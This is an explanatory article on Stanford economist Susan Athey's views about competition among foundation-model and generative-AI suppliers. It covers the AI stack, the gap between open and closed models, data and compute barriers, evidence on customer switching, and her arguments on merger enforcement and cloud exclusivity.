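# Susan Athey on Competition in Generative AI and Foundation Models

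## Who is Susan Athey, and what has she said about competition in AI?

Susan Athey is an economist at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business who works on digital markets. Between 2022 and 2024 she took leave to serve as chief economist of the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department, one of the two federal agencies that police mergers and monopolies. ChatGPT appeared a few months after she started. Since the spring of 2023 she has spoken fairly often about competition in generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request). She discusses who will be able to build it, who will control the route to customers, and what everyone else will pay. She has written only one formal paper on the subject. The rest of the record consists of talks, panels and interviews, some of which she gave as an official and some as a professor.

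### The AI stack and its vocabulary

People who study the industry usually picture it as a stack, in which each layer buys from the layer below. *Promoting Competition in AI*, a report on a workshop the U.S. Department of Justice held in 2024, describes a version from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's AI research team. The bottom layer is semiconductors, the chips that do the arithmetic. The next is cloud computing companies, which fill data centers with those chips and rent them out. The third is foundation models, and the top layer is the applications that customers see, such as an assistant that drafts a lawyer's letters. Ng pointed out that applications earn the revenue that pays for all the layers below.

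A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on very broad data, that can serve as the base for many applications. One should add to Ng's four layers the phones, app stores, browsers and search engines through which applications reach people. A single company can own several layers, which economists call vertical integration. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing, trains models and puts them into its own search engine and phone software. *All eyes on AI*, an account of the same workshop from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), explains that antitrust agencies care about the whole stack because a company that dominates one layer can threaten firms in the others.

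In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the current leaders of the model layer and say that application developers pay them for access. In a 2026 policy brief, the OECD describes foundation models as one of the more dynamic parts of the industry over the past three years, but sees structural risks at various layers of the stack. The two descriptions are compatible, since three firms can lead a market and still compete hard with each other.

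Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, its weights, until its predictions fit the data. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open, and anyone can download, run and adapt it. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights, so customers can use it only through the owner's service, on the owner's terms. Many speakers in this debate call open models "open source", though strictly that would mean releasing the training data and code as well. Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it. In a 2023 talk that ProMarket, the publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, transcribed, Athey explained that fitting a model proceeds in steps, and that fine-tuning takes some further steps on a smaller, more specialized dataset, which requires only a smaller computer.

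A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that new firms face and that protects existing ones. In a 2024 paper, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra stress computing power, data and talent as the key inputs for foundation models, and find large economies of scale. A developer pays for training once, however many customers it serves, so the biggest seller can spread that cost across the most customers.

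Multi-homing means using several competing platforms or suppliers at the same time, as drivers do when they take fares from both Uber and Lyft. In AI, a company multi-homes if its software sends each task to whichever of three models handles it most cheaply. A newcomer can win some of that company's business without persuading it to drop another supplier, but may get none if long contracts or exclusive deals tie the company to one supplier. Athey complained at the Stigler Center that much economic theory assumes how many platforms people use, when in her experience firms fight over whether people use one or several.

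### Career and commercial ties

Susan Athey worked on auctions before she turned to AI. She studied economics, computer science and mathematics at Duke University, where at seventeen she was helping an economist look for signs of collusion among bidders. She earned her doctorate at Stanford in 1995, held posts at MIT, Stanford and Harvard, and returned to Stanford in 2013, according to her official biography, Stanford GSB's *Susan Athey*. She specialized early in timber auctions and helped British Columbia's forest ministry design a pricing system based on auctions. This work is known as market design, which means choosing a market's rules so that enough bidders take part and no group of them can rig the price. In 2007 she won the John Bates Clark Medal, the American Economic Association's prize for economists under forty, and was the first woman to do so, according to WiDS's *Bringing an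 Economist's Perspective to Data Science with Susan Athey* (2020).

Microsoft hired Athey as consulting chief economist in 2007, according to Worth's *Susan Athey*, and Stanford says she held the role for six years. "I got to see a search engine when nobody knew how it worked," she has said. She learned machine learning there, at a time when most of her fellow economists told her that data mining was a waste of effort. Her later research combined machine learning with causal inference, which uses statistics to work out what caused what. Before ChatGPT came out, she had also built a small model similar to a language model. It learned from millions of résumés to predict a worker's next job, much as a language model predicts the next word, and she then fine-tuned it on representative government surveys. Her remarks about how firms might adapt other people's models therefore draw on her own small-scale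 experience of adapting one.

Athey's years at Microsoft are also a commercial tie that readers may want to consider. Microsoft competed with Google in search, and a questioner at the Stigler Center recalled that around 2010 Athey, then working for Microsoft, fiercely criticized Google's business model in a presentation to an antitrust audience. Recall's *"Economics & AI" Fireside Chat* (2024), a machine-generated summary of one of her later talks, credits her with helping to convince Microsoft to build its cloud business, Azure. If her six years there ran without a break, the job ended around 2013, long before anyone sold generative AI. Microsoft has since begun renting computing power to AI developers and become a major backer of OpenAI.

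Athey has also sat on company boards. In January 2020 WiDS listed Expedia (travel), Lending Club (loans), Rover (pet care), Turo (car sharing) and Ripple (payments and cryptocurrency). Stanford's current biography mentions her board service in the past tense and doesn't name the companies. An undated directory entry, *Susan Athey*, adds an academic affiliation with Keystone Strategy, a consultancy. None of the five companies develops foundation models or makes chips. Most run marketplaces, so their interest in AI is closer to that of a buyer, and of a business that needs another company's phone or search engine to reach its customers.

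Athey was a founding associate director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, where she is now a senior fellow. She has described the project as partly a response to an earlier failure by academics, who she said in Chicago were not ready and lacked the right framework when the big technology firms arose.

Athey began her Justice Department post in the summer of 2022, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Economics at the Antitrust Agencies* (2023). She led work on the 2023 rewrite of the merger guidelines, which set out how the agencies judge whether a deal harms competition. She also recruited people with technical backgrounds, arguing that a merger involving AI is easier to judge with help from someone who has built such software. While in the post, she was also president of the American Economic Association in 2023.

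### What she has said, and in what capacity

The record begins in late April 2023, when Athey gave a keynote at the Stigler Center's annual antitrust conference. She was in office at the time but said she was giving her own opinions, and she declined to comment on particular companies, so her statements from these years are hard to connect to any one firm. Most of the keynote was about mergers. AI came up because her host, Tommaso Valletti, who had held the equivalent job in Europe, asked about it. She replied largely with open questions about how many big models there would be and how many of them would use data that nobody else could get. She said that nobody knew, including the people building the models.

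By 12 July 2023 Athey had more of a position. CEPR's *GEN AI & Market Power* (2023), the transcript of a Centre for Economic Policy Research webinar, records a panel discussion in which she and the other speakers disagreed. Daron Acemoglu of MIT thought a duopoly of Microsoft with OpenAI and Google was a real possibility. Andreas Mundt, president of the German competition authority, expected AI to strengthen the established platforms because they already owned the cloud, the data and the applications. Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto saw mostly new entry and wanted to wait. Athey, whom the program listed as both a Stanford professor and the Division's chief economist, focused less on the largest companies than on the many businesses that would adopt AI. For them, she said, a shift in technology creates a brief period in which leadership can change. The chair, Cristina Caffarra, grouped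 her with Gans as an optimist, but in her closing remarks Athey said both that everyone should be "incredibly worried about future market power" and that she was cautiously optimistic because regulators were learning faster than in the past.

In the spring of 2024, Athey held a public conversation with Jonathan Levin, then dean of the business school, which posted the video on 17 May. According to Recall's summary, she worried that dominant firms might buy up rivals or sign exclusive deals, found open models somewhat reassuring, and suggested that the US government consider building an open language model. Software wrote the summary, so it is a fair guide to the topics but unreliable for her wording.

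Two weeks later, on 30 May 2024, the Antitrust Division held the largest event in the record, a day-long public workshop at Stanford, together with SIEPR and the business school. Athey oversaw the program. The U.S. Department of Justice's official agenda, *Workshop on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists her as moderator of the first two conversations, one with Ng and one with Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Her superior, Jonathan Kanter, the assistant attorney general for antitrust, opened the day. In his speech, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*, he warned that AI's need for data and computing power could give already dominant firms a substantial advantage. Athey's own statements about data are less gloomy.

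The speakers included Věra Jourová of the European Commission, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, in a recording, Senator Amy Klobuchar. Victor Peng, president of the chipmaker AMD, spoke about hardware, as did people from VMware and the French model developer Mistral AI. The panel on foundation models included Karen Croxson of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, an executive from Salesforce, and partners in two venture capital firms, Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. Other sessions covered health care, regulation and creators' rights, the last with the chief negotiator of the actors' union.

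Nobody on the agenda represented OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or Nvidia. Their absence matters most for the one point on which SIEPR says the participants agreed, that open source is critical to innovation and fair competition in AI. Mistral releases open models, and investors in startups like cheap models for their companies to build on. The leading sellers of closed models had no panelist to argue the other side, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds (though Meta, then the best-known American developer of open models, was also missing).

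In an interview on the sidelines of the event, Athey said that policymakers had been educating themselves about AI in a way she had never seen before, but that they still needed to understand the competitive challenges and trade-offs "at a deeper level". She gave the tension between safety worries and the competitive benefits of open models as an example of a trade-off that economists could help to weigh. The Justice Department's report on the event summarizes the panelists' views, with a disclaimer that they do not necessarily represent those of the Division. They may not be Athey's views either, since she asked the questions in the conversations with Liang and Ng.

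Athey's slides for the International Monetary Fund date from November 2024. By January 2025 she was a former official and was speaking more bluntly. She warned that "we're going to have riots" if enforcers fail to ensure that AI's benefits reach consumers. Eichelberger (2025) reported the remark for the news service MLex in *Former US DOJ economist Athey warns of 'riots' if antitrust gets AI wrong*. At SIEPR's economic summit that year, she shared a panel with Dennis Carlton and Howard Shelanski, both former antitrust officials. SIEPR's *The next battleground in antitrust?* reports her prediction that a new entrant in mobile devices was as likely as at any time in fifteen years, because AI companies would want to offer products that the existing phone makers would not allow.

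The formal paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, came out in September 2025, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued it as a working paper in November. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that imports AI at a price and examine when market power among the suppliers leaves displaced workers worse off. Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist, had earlier held the same Justice Department post as Athey. The NBER lists the paper as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The paper is the only item in the record whose assumptions readers can inspect and change.

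She expressed the same worry more plainly in *The future of the innovation economy*, an undated Stanford Engineering podcast episode that she taped before an audience in New York with Fei-Fei Li and Neale Mahoney. She said that countries that buy AI at a high price and then automate much of their labor could see wages fall while prices stay up. They probably taped the episode around 10 September 2025, in the same month as the paper. Mahoney mentions a *Wall Street Journal* article from nine days before on Americans' loss of faith in the American dream, which fits a poll that the newspaper published at the start of that month.

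On 20 November 2025, Athey joined a panel on public policy for AI with Era Dabla-Norris of the IMF and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, according to the program in SIEPR's *AI & the Economy* (2025). A personal site, washi4, describes a 2026 Stanford Leadership Forum panel on which she discussed AI's effect on jobs and inequality. No statement by her from 2026 on competition among AI suppliers has been found.

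## What does Athey think decides whether the market for AI models is competitive?

Athey thinks competition depends largely on how much better the best closed models are than the open models that anyone can run. She expects moderate prices and wide use of AI if the gap is small, and a few expensive suppliers and slower adoption if it is large. She presented these cases on a single slide of her 2024 IMF deck, *Opportunities and Challenges for AI Adoption*, as two of many possible scenarios, and gave no probabilities.

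| | Open scenario | Closed scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Closed models are better, but open ones are "good enough" after fine-tuning and add-ons | Closed models are much better |
| Supply of models | Clouds host many models and help them work together | One general-purpose service dominates, perhaps with its own app store, and a usage data flywheel keeps entrants out |
| Price of models | Closed models charge, with open ones as an alternative | High |
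| Applications | Competitive prices | Barriers to entry |
| Writers and other creators | Perhaps a market for their data | Squeezed by dominant AI platforms |
| Adoption | Widespread | Slower, and concentrated where profits are high |

### From the quality gap to prices

Closed models are better in both columns, so Athey's argument depends on open models being a credible alternative, not on their winning. The slide lists outcomes without the steps between them, but ordinary price theory can fill them in. Suppose a law firm gets $10 of value when a closed model summarizes a file and $9 when an open model does. The open model costs $1 to run, so using it leaves the firm $8 ahead. The seller of the closed model has to leave the firm at least that well off, so it can charge at most $2. Without the open model, it could charge almost $10.

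The open model's price stays near its running cost because its developer has published the weights, so any company with enough chips can offer it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that more than twenty companies were hosting some of the open models they studied. Adoption depends on price, because software that saves a small business $5 a file is worth building when the model costs $2 a file but not when it costs $10. At the higher price, only the most valuable uses go ahead. Athey's usage data flywheel would then widen the gap, since the leading model would attract users whose data improved it further.

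In the Stanford Engineering podcast, the host, Russ Altman, said that the winners in social media and ride sharing tended to be monopolies or near-monopolies, and asked whether this was a feature of the innovation economy. Athey replied that economies of scale often do produce concentration, but that "even a little bit of competition is a lot better than none." She worried about a firm that can in effect tax the whole economy, and gave the example of payment card companies, which take a small slice of every transaction. She accepted that firms need a return on their inventions, but said that excessive charges discourage innovation by everyone who has to pay them.

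She then said that a free AI model that is "pretty good" can lower the price for every business that uses language models. At the time, probably September 2025, she thought the market was doing "reasonably well". Her standard requires only an alternative good enough to limit what the leaders can charge, not dozens of equal competitors.

### Computing power, data and talent

Somebody has to be able to build that alternative. In another of her IMF slides, Athey contrasts foundation models with the machine learning of the 2010s, when companies worked in silos and faced barriers to adopting it. Foundation models already contain general learning that applications do not have to recreate. This makes AI easier for companies to use, but it also moves much of the cost to the few companies that train the models.

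Athey and Scott Morton point to Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips and warn that a single bottleneck in the stack can raise prices for the final customer. They do not estimate the cost of entry, but Korinek and Vipra give some figures in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), in which they thank Athey for comments. The research group Epoch estimated that the computing needed to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and spending on computing for frontier models had been roughly tripling every year. Yet Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within seventeen months it had one of the top three models. The barrier seems to be money, so rich newcomers can still enter.

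Open models only partly lower this barrier. A company that downloads one doesn't pay to train it, but still needs its own chips or a cloud provider's to run it. Athey's open scenario could therefore come true for models while Nvidia kept its hold on the chip market.

**Usage data.** Athey's slide lists the flywheel as a barrier in the closed scenario, but she gives no evidence of its strength. Abbott and Marar (2025), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, doubt that it is strong. They argue that people join a social network because their friends are on it, but nobody values a language model for its number of users. They accept that feedback from more users can improve a model, but think the volume of data matters less as models become specialized. In their example, a facial recognition system for a large American city does better with 100,000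 varied faces than with a million faces of one sex or race.

**Proprietary data.** Athey and Scott Morton also worry that incumbents in consumer and business software can close off data that AI needs to work well. Korinek and Vipra add that developers are running short of good public text, while large technology companies hold searches, emails and photos. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, goes further and treats data as a central source of market power, because a dominant firm can combine data from several markets and several stages of building AI.

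Abbott and Marar reply that entrants can license data, collect it from the public web or generate it artificially, and that most popular models were trained on public data. They cite sixteen laboratories whose models had overtaken OpenAI's original GPT-4 by November 2024, a count Korinek and Vipra also give. The count is good evidence that the need for data did not stop companies from building capable models. It is weaker evidence that they could win customers, because Abbott and Marar also report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both built on OpenAI's technology, together held 73.8% of the chatbot market in January 2025.

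The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a barrier to entry. For Abbott and Marar, an entry cost is a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than the proposed remedy would. *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026), published by Truth on the Market, repeats the argument with the test that a barrier must be durable. Athey uses the term more loosely. The two sides also have different data in mind. Joshua Gans, whom Korinek and Vipra cite, separates the data used to train a model from the input data the model needs to do a job. An entrant can train an excellent model on public text and still be unable to write a useful sales forecast, because another company's software holds the customer's records. The Mercatus argument answers the worry about training data fairly well but mostly doesn't resolve the worry about customers' records.

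Athey mentions talent only in passing, as a national asset. The 2025 paper lists it with data, finance and computing power as something that might give a country better options when it bargains with foreign AI suppliers. She doesn't explain how a shortage of researchers protects the leading laboratories, but Korinek and Vipra do. They argue that researchers prefer employers with enough computing power for cutting-edge work, so a company with more chips than its rivals tends to attract better researchers too.

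### Open models and safety

If open models do so much to restrain prices, a rule against releasing them would lead to higher prices. The argument for such a rule is safety, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back or control who uses them. Athey told SIEPR at the 2024 workshop that economists should help weigh safety against competition, but she did not say which should take priority.

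Percy Liang and Andrew Ng, whom Athey interviewed on stage that day, were more willing to take a position. Liang said he saw no substantial evidence that open models add much to the harm bad actors could do without them. Ng, according to the U.S. Department of Justice report, wanted government to regulate applications rather than models. He compared a foundation model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or guide a bomb. He also wanted public agencies to support open models through their purchasing.

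Athey's later remarks lean toward openness. In the podcast she recalled "a bit of a push" to hold back open models because people were scared of them, and said the conversation changed after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own. In their paper, she and Scott Morton leave open whether a country should regulate open models for national security, and note that DeepSeek showed how hard it may be to stop other countries from catching up. That difficulty is a reason to doubt that one country's ban would achieve much, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the models are, which Athey has not tried to estimate. The disagreement has continued since the workshop. The Star's *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants tight regulation of AI on national security grounds, with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who calls open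 models crucial to a balanced industry.

### What consumers do

The best evidence on whether customers are captive comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), published two years after the IMF slides. It uses credit and debit card records covering 174 million US consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026 to track payments to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In April 2026, about 2.9% of consumers were paying at least one of these companies; 2.4% were paying OpenAI and 0.5% Anthropic. Nearly all subscribers were on plans of $30 a month or less. People earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as people earning under $50,000.

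Depending on the provider, between 20% and 45% of subscribers remain after a year, which is lower than for many other subscription products. This alone doesn't prove that those who left went to a rival, since some may have stopped paying for AI altogether. But Egan and colleagues also found that switching rises around major model releases, as one would expect if customers were following quality. Many people pay for more than one service, though this has become less common as services have become able to do more. This fall in multi-homing is compatible with stronger competition, because services that do the same things compete for one subscription.

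Egan and colleagues then built a model of demand to explain consumers' choices. Someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may like AI a great deal, or may find that each makes the other more useful. The distinction matters because a rival is little threat to a company if its product makes the company's own more valuable. The researchers separated the two explanations by following the same people over time. They found that consumers differ widely in their taste for AI in general but only slightly in their attachment to a particular company. Consumers are also very sensitive to price and increasingly treat the services as close substitutes. The researchers conclude that consumers will probably keep a large share of the benefit, unless one provider reaches a level of quality that the others cannot match.

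So far, these results count against Athey's closed scenario. Competition among the four companies in the card data, which all sell their own proprietary services, seems to be keeping prices in check even though the products studied include no open model. Athey's slide plays down this possibility. She and Scott Morton do allow that "competitive entrants, or fast followers" could discipline the leaders, but the main difference between the two IMF scenarios is whether models are open or closed.

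The study is less informative about the flywheel. Egan and colleagues note that AI companies generally do not train on their business customers' data, so consumers are the likely source of usage data, and a company whose subscribers keep leaving would seem to gain less from the flywheel. But the study leaves out people who use the free versions, who also supply data and may be less likely to switch. Andrey Fradkin said in *One LLM to rule them all?*, a podcast he recorded with Benzell in May 2025, that consumers are strongly inclined to stay with a default and would not switch very actively.

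A study of app-store data for seven AI assistants, summarized by the University of Maryland's Smith School, found that major launches up to December 2025 tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that the leading assistants took users from one another. This seems to conflict with the idea that the assistants are close substitutes. The most likely explanation is that the market was still gaining new users, who are easier to win than a rival's customers.

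### What businesses do

Egan and colleagues also exclude purchases by businesses, the buyers Athey cares most about. The main evidence on businesses comes from Demirer and colleagues, who used records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. (Two of the four work at Microsoft and a third, Fradkin, is affiliated with Amazon. Both companies sell access to models.) The share of firms using several models rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent more than 90% of their work to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. At the least, it means that many businesses have tried another supplier and could move if prices rose.

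Supply looks healthy in the same data. The number of companies creating models on OpenRouter grew from 43 to 85 during 2025, mostly through developers of open models, and the leading model usually held its place for only a few months. A given level of ability had become about a thousand times cheaper since 2023. The gap between open and closed models is harder to interpret. Open models handled under 30% of the text in the 2025 data, even though they cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeat the 90% figure in their 2026 version of the study.

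On a simple reading of Athey's open scenario, that price difference should not last, because a closed model cannot cost ten times as much as an equally good open one and keep most of the business. So either the benchmarks don't measure something buyers value, or switching is costly. Evidence supports both explanations. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that closed models are still used for high-value work and open ones for cheap work in bulk, and that demand responds only weakly to price. Frank Nagle, whose research with Daniel Yue is described by MIT Sloan, says some companies have valid worries about switching costs, while others are acting on misconceptions. He and Yue estimate that moving work to suitable open models could save about $25 billion a year before switching costs. Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* reports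 that, by Nagle and Yue's measure, open models have about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and soon narrow the gap.

Whether a model is "good enough" therefore depends on the buyer and the job. Many buyers are content with a weaker model for translation or role-play, and the open scenario largely describes the market for those uses. Programmers mostly want a model near the frontier, and sellers of closed models can still charge them a large premium.

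The balance has probably moved toward open models since those data ended. The Star reported in September 2026 that American companies were adopting them and that Chinese open models had increasingly caught up with closed ones. In Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the spending-management company Ramp, expected American developers to respond to the Chinese models by holding down prices or releasing good open models of their own, which is the mechanism Athey describes. A startup founder in the same story was less sure and thought the big American companies might have to charge more.

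### The case for expecting concentration anyway

The founder's doubt has some theoretical support. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra described the market as fiercely competitive. The top two models were so close that users preferred the leader's answer only 55% of the time, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They still thought the market might concentrate, because training costs were rising fast, which increases the largest seller's advantage of scale. If rivals compete prices down to running costs, nobody earns back the cost of training. Investors can cover the shortfall for a while, but eventually some developers may have to give up, and those that remain can raise prices. So low prices and customers who switch readily don't prove that competition will last. Egan and colleagues show that demand gives sellers little protection, but that doesn't settle how many sellers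 the market can support. Athey and Scott Morton recognize a version of this problem when they warn that cutting monopoly profits too hard might weaken the incentive to build better models.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj are more pessimistic in *Old Moats for New Models*, for different reasons. They argue that the leaders are protected by their control of what a developer needs besides the idea, including computing power, private training data and the data that users generate. They do not expect patents or secrecy to keep competitors out for long. They expect newcomers to build applications on top of a few companies' models, much as developers do on smartphones. They think the best hope for open models is a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away to hurt its rivals, and they had Meta in mind.

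So far the supply of open models has been broader than they feared. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers have joined Meta, and OpenAI released an open model in 2025. But each of these companies publishes its weights for its own reasons and can stop, and in her open scenario Athey assumes that someone will keep paying to train models that others may use for free. In her 2024 conversation with Levin, she suggested that the US government might build an open model. That model would not depend on any company's strategy, but the government would have to build a new version every time the frontier moved, and the cost of doing so has been rising steeply.

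## What does she think antitrust enforcers should watch?

Athey thinks enforcers should watch what a dominant company does when a newcomer might succeed. The company can buy the newcomer, tie up the partners it needs, or block its access to customers. She set out this reasoning in her April 2023 Stigler Center keynote and was applying it to generative AI by July.

### Few ways in

In the keynote, which ProMarket transcribed, Athey said that most newcomers' business plans fail in a market with large economies of scale or network effects (where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it). An MBA student might think of ten that wouldn't work, and no venture capitalist would fund them. The few that work involve starting in a niche, offering something different, or taking advantage of a shift in technology. The incumbent can learn this short list too, then buy each threatening firm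 while that firm is small and, in principle, keep its position indefinitely.

Athey gave no figures, but an invented example shows why such purchases can be profitable. Suppose an incumbent earns $100 million without a rival, and a startup has a one in ten chance of becoming an equal rival, in which case each would earn $40 million. The startup is then worth an average of $4 million to its owners, and removing it is worth $6 million to the incumbent. Both gain from a sale at $5 million, but customers lose a one in ten chance of lower prices. An agency that must show that this particular startup would have become a rival will usually fail, because it probably wouldn't have. This supports Athey's interest in sequences of mergers, since an incumbent that buys every such startup protects its monopoly even though each purchase does little expected harm.

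An incumbent can get much the same result by contract. If some important participants can be reached only through the existing platform, an entrant has little to offer everyone else. The incumbent therefore has a reason to acquire those participants or sign them to long contracts. Exclusive use of some data can have the same effect. The owner of an operating system can also favor one application over another. Athey said that short-term behavior of this kind can have long-term effects when applications have scale economies of their own.

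She called all of this classic antitrust, with more steps in the logic than usual. She also said that the most productive firm has little reason to become more productive if nobody threatens to displace it, which was her answer to the argument that mergers help by moving business to that firm.

Tommaso Valletti asked what AI changes for an enforcer. Athey's most practical suggestion was to distinguish between kinds of data. Data that anyone can buy is a weaker barrier to entry than data that a company can get only by having users and running experiments on them. She also wondered whether a firm that serves many customers in one industry would become better at correcting a model's mistakes there, and how much of that work the main model would eventually take over. If the main model takes over most of the work, building a specialized application is a less promising way to enter the market.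 A later questioner raised pricing software that might help competitors keep prices high. Athey said she had become more concerned about this, and expected enforcers to remain somewhat behind the firms.

In the July webinar that CEPR transcribed, she said that leading firms survive a change of technology by buying nascent competitors, interfering with their distribution, and using long contracts to make switching costly. She added that an agency that misses its chance to act during such a change may not get another for some time, and she wanted enforcers to use their tools "earlier and more assertively".

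Joshua Gans disagreed with her about timing. He said that twenty years earlier he would never have guessed that Apple would become the world's largest company. An agency that acts early may watch the wrong firms, or protect the incumbents it means to expose to competition. He would block mergers between companies that clearly look like future competitors, and worry less about purchases of minor complements. His objection applies to Athey's approach because it requires somebody to recognize a threat while it is small. One possible reply is that the incumbent has already recognized the threat. If it pays far more than the startup could earn alone, it may be trying to remove a rival, though it may also have a better use for the product.

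### Microsoft, Netscape and the merger guidelines

At the 2025 SIEPR summit, Athey illustrated the problem with a hypothetical purchase of Netscape, which made a rival web browser, by Microsoft. In the 1990s, Microsoft used its power over personal computers to crush Netscape. According to SIEPR, if Microsoft had bought Netscape instead, the merger guidelines at the time would not have covered the purchase, and regulators might well have allowed it.

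Netscape threatened Microsoft even though the two didn't compete in the main market, operating systems. Programs that run inside a browser can run on any computer, so a customer who uses only those programs has less need of Windows. Athey said that with control of Netscape, Microsoft could have stopped Apple from growing and could have killed Google.

The second half of the claim is open to doubt. Microsoft won the browser market anyway, with most people using Internet Explorer in the early 2000s, and Google still grew. But by then a government antitrust settlement limited how Microsoft could treat rivals, so this history doesn't show what Microsoft would have done without that oversight.

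The merger guidelines that Athey helped rewrite in 2023 address such purchases directly. Under the sixth of the eleven guidelines, a merger can break the law by entrenching or extending a dominant position. This covers buying a firm that might grow into a rival or one that might help other rivals grow, and the latter describes Netscape well. The eighth allows the agencies to examine a series of acquisitions together, and the eleventh covers minority stakes. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) describes the document as a major departure from its predecessors and a sign of more aggressive enforcement. Athey calls the logic classic antitrust, which makes it sound less new. Both descriptions can be right, since old principles may still lead an agency to challenge deals it used to ignore.

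While still in office, Athey said that the guidelines should be fit for the AI industry, according to MLex's *New US merger guidelines, entrenchment theories fit for tackling AI*. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reports that after the administration changed, the leaders of both agencies confirmed on 18 February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. As chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, Ferguson (2025) told his staff in the memo *Merger Guidelines* to use the guidelines when reviewing deals.

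The effect of the guidelines also depends on how strictly the agencies apply them. In Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, from July 2026, attorneys at Paul Weiss describe the Justice Department's new review procedure as commercially friendly and a departure from the previous administration's approach. Athey thought much of the benefit came from deals that companies never attempt. She said at the Stigler Center that a buyer that can choose between two targets will avoid the one likely to face a long and risky review. If buyers expect an easier review, the same guidelines will deter fewer of them.

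Enforcers may next have to review purchases of struggling AI companies. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Such purchases are harder to judge than the one in the invented example, because a struggling developer may be about to close anyway, in which case blocking its sale preserves no competition.

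### Clouds and model developers

In her IMF slides, Athey lists "possible exclusives" between a foundation model and other layers of the stack as a feature of the closed scenario. She doesn't explain how they would arise, but Jayesh Govindarajan of Salesforce did at the 2024 workshop, according to the U.S. Department of Justice report. He called foundation models low-level building blocks on which companies will build entire stacks. If each large cloud has an exclusive relationship with the first companies built on top of it, the result is a set of exclusive vertical stacks.

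For a customer, this would mean that choosing a model also means choosing a cloud. A company that wants the model has to rent its computing from that provider, and once it has built its software there, moving is expensive. Another cloud may lose the business even if it charges less. A new model developer has the opposite problem, because it needs a cloud willing to sell its model alongside the favored one. (Salesforce builds on other companies' models and competes with Microsoft in business software, so Govindarajan was partly describing a risk to his own employer.)

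David George of Andreessen Horowitz, on the same panel, said the cloud providers seemed instead to be trying to commoditize models, using their power to keep anyone from earning much at the model layer. This is closer to Athey's open scenario. It is good for companies that buy AI, at least at first, but less good for model developers, and it leaves the cloud providers in a strong position to decide who earns what.

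So far exclusivity has weakened. Gans wrongly said in the July 2023 debate that there was no exclusivity between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had announced that January that it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Two years later it gave up exclusivity on new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal. By November 2025 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold Anthropic's models through their clouds, although Amazon and Google were major investors in the company. A developer presumably wants customers on every cloud, and more chips than any one provider can spare. Athey listed exclusives only as a possibility, so this doesn't refute her, but it makes that part of the closed scenario look less likely than it did in 2024.

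Investments can affect competition without any exclusive contract. Karen Croxson of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told the workshop that her team had identified more than 90 interconnected investments involving the biggest technology firms. She said such arrangements can be opaque and need active monitoring. In July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. They warned about concentrated control of key inputs, companies extending existing market power into AI, and partnerships that large firms might use to co-opt competitive threats. They proposed fair dealing, interoperability and choice as guiding principles. The agency heads signed the statement while Athey was at the Justice Department, so it is evidence of official policy at the time, not of her own opinion.

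Jonathan Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, defends the cloud partnerships as an efficient division of labor. Research laboratories can train models but cannot easily finance the data centers that cloud companies already own and want to put to valuable use. Barnett also objects that regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain have opened investigations and considered preemptive action in a young market, before anyone can identify significant harm to competition. One of his examples is the Justice Department's attempt to impose a notification requirement on Google in the search case.

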